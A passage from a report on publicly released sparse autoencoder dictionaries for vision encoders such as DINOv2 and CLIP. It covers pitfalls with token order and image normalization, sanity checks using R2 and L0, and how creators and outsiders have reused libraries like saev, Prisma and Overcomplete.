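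DINOv2 with registers outputs the CLS token first, then four register tokens, then the patch tokens. Code written for the model without registers drops the first token and keeps the next 256. When run on the register version, that code treats the four registers as patches and loses the last four patches, which shifts the whole heat map by four squares.

**Image preparation.** CLIP subtracts 0.481 from the red channel and divides by 0.269. ImageNet models usually use 0.485 and 0.229, which turn the red value of a fully red pixel into 2.25 instead of 1.93. If the encoder uses only the central square of a 640 × 480 photograph, the crop removes 80 pixels from each side, and a heat map stretched over the full photograph will mark the wrong places near the edges.

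A test on a few hundred images catches most of these mistakes. The user calculates R2 and L0 and compares them with the scores on the card, preferably using images from the training collection, since both numbers change with the data. If the card lists no scores, the user can test raw, centered and length-1 input to see which gives the best R2 relative to its own variance. This would show which normalization to use for the saev dictionaries. For DINOv2 without registers, the test should leave out the high-norm tokens, because they alone can produce an excellent R2.

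R2 is less likely to expose errors in token order or image preparation, since the vectors still come from the right encoder and layer. A photograph with one small object in a corner is a better test, because the latents for that object should be active in the same corner of the map.

### Uses by the creators and their colleagues

Insect trait annotation is the most developed practical use. In the pipeline that Pahuja and colleagues built with saev, the SAE selects the body parts to mark, and a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describes them. Either model can introduce errors, so a wrong description of a wing doesn't necessarily mean the latent failed. The intended uses include training classifiers such as BioCLIP on the annotated images. Stevens, the main author of saev, also co-wrote the study.

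Stevens and colleagues built two web demonstrations, one for editing the patches that a bird classifier receives and another for a segmentation model. A later version of their paper, *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025), emphasizes that a single SAE supports edits for both tasks without retraining either model. It also calls the demonstrations "qualitative", which is more cautious than the first version's claim that SAEs "reliably" find and manipulate features. Hugging Face has listed both demonstrations as "sleeping", meaning that they shut down after a period without visitors and may have to be restarted.

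Joseph and colleagues used Prisma's CLIP dictionaries mainly to study SAEs themselves, in the L0 and loss measurements described earlier. *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs*, a post by a Prisma contributor, reports that the library was also useful for the contributor's research on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a model misclassify it.

Bohacek trained the 32,000-latent DINOv2 dictionary for a project with Fel and others on "conceptual blindspots" in image generators. A large dictionary helps here because a blindspot is easiest to find when the concept has its own latent. But the method cannot find blindspots for concepts that DINOv2 does not represent, because even a larger dictionary would have no latents for them.

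Zaigrajew and colleagues used their CLIP dictionaries to search for similar images by concept and to look for biases in a CelebA face classifier. They trained these SAEs themselves, as Pach and colleagues did for their LLaVA experiments.

### Reuse by outsiders

In the documented cases, code has been reused more widely than trained dictionaries. saev began as a copy of Hugo Fry's code, which was adapted from Joseph Bloom's, and *CLIP ViT L scope* also reuses some of Fry's code. Pach and colleagues used a public dictionary-learning library by Samuel Marks. The most consequential example is Brzozowski and Chung's objection to archetypal SAEs. They did not write the Overcomplete library, and without its public notebook and code they could not have checked the original claims as directly.

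The three publications listed in Overcomplete's documentation are examples of use by the library's creator, Fel, who is an author of all three. The uses of trained dictionaries described above also involve people who helped make the dictionary or the library behind it.

Download counts suggest some wider interest. Monthly downloads were 185 for Bohacek's dictionary, 149 for Prisma's layer 11 TopK SAE, and between 11 and 20 for each of the three saev dictionaries. These counts are a weak measure because they come from different months, and because one person can download a file many times or use a single copy for years.
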